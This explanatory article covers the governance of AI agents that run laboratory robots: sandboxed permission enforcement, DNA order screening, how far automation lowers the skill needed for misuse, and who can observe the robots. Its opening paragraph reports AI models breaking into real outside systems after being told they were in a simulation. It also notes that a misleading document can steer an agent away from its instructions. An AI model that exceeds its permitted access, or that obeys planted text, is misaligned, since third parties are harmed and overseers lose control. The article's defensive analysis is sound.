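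Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that Claude models broke into real outside systems after being told they were in a simulation. A configuration error had given them internet access. Similar confusion could arise in a laboratory, where the same code can drive a simulator or a robot. Laboratories should therefore use separate login details for the two, so that an agent that wrongly believes it is in a simulation cannot operate the robot.

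On 2 December 2026 Tecan announced that AI agents would be able to plan, simulate and carry out protocols on its laboratory robots, with restrictions enforced by OpenShell, a program from Nvidia. OpenShell runs the agent in a contained environment, manages its login details and limits its outgoing connections to approved destinations. It also logs every request for access, including those it blocks.

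The main idea is to keep the agent from deciding what it can access. An instruction such as "use only robot A" in a prompt works only if the model follows it, and a misleading document could cause the model to do something else. NVIDIA says OpenShell denies access by default and grants only the permissions needed for the stated task. It enforces the policy outside the agent's process, where the model's output cannot change the decision. NVIDIA describes this as adding security to the environment instead of to the model or the application. If the policy lists only robot A, a request from the agent to connect to robot B fails regardless of the reasons the agent gives.

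This is a sound design, but there is little evidence yet of how well it works in a laboratory. Hal Wehrenberg, a Tecan vice president, said agentic control "is no longer a vision; it is now a reality". The announcement includes no customer names or test results. A useful trial would give agents tasks likely to lead them to exceed their permissions, then count how many forbidden requests got through and how many legitimate ones OpenShell blocked. Blocked legitimate requests matter because staff who face constant refusals tend to loosen the policy.

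The policy can also be wrong. If someone lists a real robot as an approved destination for a simulated task, OpenShell will let the agent reach it. None of the four restrictions in Tecan's announcement concerns the experiment itself, so an agent with permission to use robot A could still add ten times the correct amount of reagent to every well.

Limits in the instrument's driver could catch some of those errors. Anthropic says Tecan is adding support for the Model Hardware Standard to its Fluent liquid handlers, and Automata to its laboratory software. Anthropic does not name Opentrons among the companies involved. OpenShell could control which machines an agent can reach, while a Fluent's driver could limit what the agent makes the Fluent do. A scientist would still have to decide whether the experiment made sense.

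### Screening DNA orders and customers

Permission controls offer little protection if the person who sets them intends to cause harm. Policy on deliberate misuse of biology therefore concentrates on materials and customers. A pipetting robot does not make DNA from raw chemicals, so most laboratories order it from specialist companies. To screen an order, the seller compares its sequence with sequences of concern and checks who the customer is and whether the order has a legitimate purpose. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to screen both sequences and customers.

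The US government has relied mainly on its research funding to encourage screening of synthetic DNA orders. In 2024, a framework from the White House science office told federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan again called for funded institutions to use suppliers with strong screening and customer checks, and for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would legally require sellers to screen orders.

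Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. Neither the American framework nor the British guidance covers purchases of ordinary pipetting robots. That seems reasonable, since thousands of laboratories use these machines for routine work and owning one reveals almost nothing about a person's intentions.

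### Whether automation lowers the skill needed for misuse

The concern is that AI and robots could replace skills that once took years to learn. A model can explain a method and write the code, and a robot can pipette more consistently than a beginner. In a 2025 RAND paper, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued that earlier assessments had put too much weight on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In their view, a model can put much of it into words. In the *ABC-Bench* test, a model wrote a working script for a Flex, which supports part of this argument. Anthropic also says its hardware standard cuts the time needed to connect instruments from weeks or months to hours or minutes, which removes another job for a specialist.

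Pipetting is only one of the obstacles to misuse. A robot owner still needs the right materials, suitable facilities and people who can tell why an experiment has failed. The US National Academies concluded in March 2025 that AI design tools had not removed the difficulty of physically making and testing what they design. In experiments with legitimate aims, Ginkgo and Genentech both needed staff to find the physical causes of faults.

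A trial that the research organisation Active Site published in February 2026 tested the question more directly. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted biology tasks, some with language models and the rest with only the internet. About 5 percent of those with models completed the core tasks, compared with 7 percent of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The group with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so the result does not rule out a modest benefit.

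The trial is good evidence that the mid-2025 models it used did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. Because those models are older and the participants worked by hand, it is weak evidence about a newer model combined with a robot. Neither the RAND paper nor the National Academies report measured how much a cheap robot adds. Automation probably lowers the skill needed for repetitive liquid handling much more than for the rest of the work.

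The case for controlling materials is stronger because it does not depend on settling this argument. Better models may weaken the protection that tacit skill provides, but a check on a DNA order works the same way however capable the customer's software is. Developers can also add safeguards. Anthropic says it is preparing a physical safety roadmap to strengthen its policies and enforcement against misuse, and will publish findings from the preview when it releases the standard as open source. These plans do not yet show how the company would recognise a harmful experiment among a long series of ordinary instrument commands.

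### Who can observe the robot

In a private laboratory, the owner's colleagues are best placed to notice misuse. A university may also have a biosafety committee that reviews certain projects before they start, and the FDA can inspect electronic systems covered by Part 11. Nobody outside the laboratory routinely watches the robot. The camera on a Flex is off by default, and Compliance Ready Software keeps its records on the instrument. Opentrons could presumably see a request typed into OpentronsAI, but not necessarily a Python protocol that a scientist wrote on her own computer.

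A central laboratory can observe far more because its staff know who the customer is, receive the samples or designs, and control the machines. They can compare an unusual order with the customer's earlier ones, ask about it, refuse it, or stop a run. If governments want to set rules for customer checks, they have relatively few such companies to work with.

The provider may still not know what a customer plans to do with a protein it tests, and drug companies often want to reveal as little as possible about unpublished work. The provider's staff also need enough time and biological knowledge to question orders, even though an agent can submit hundreds. Constant outside monitoring of private laboratories is hard to justify for ordinary pipetting robots, because it would expose much confidential research to find very rare misuse. Checks on customers at central laboratories are easier to justify,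 because the provider already has to read the order to carry it out.
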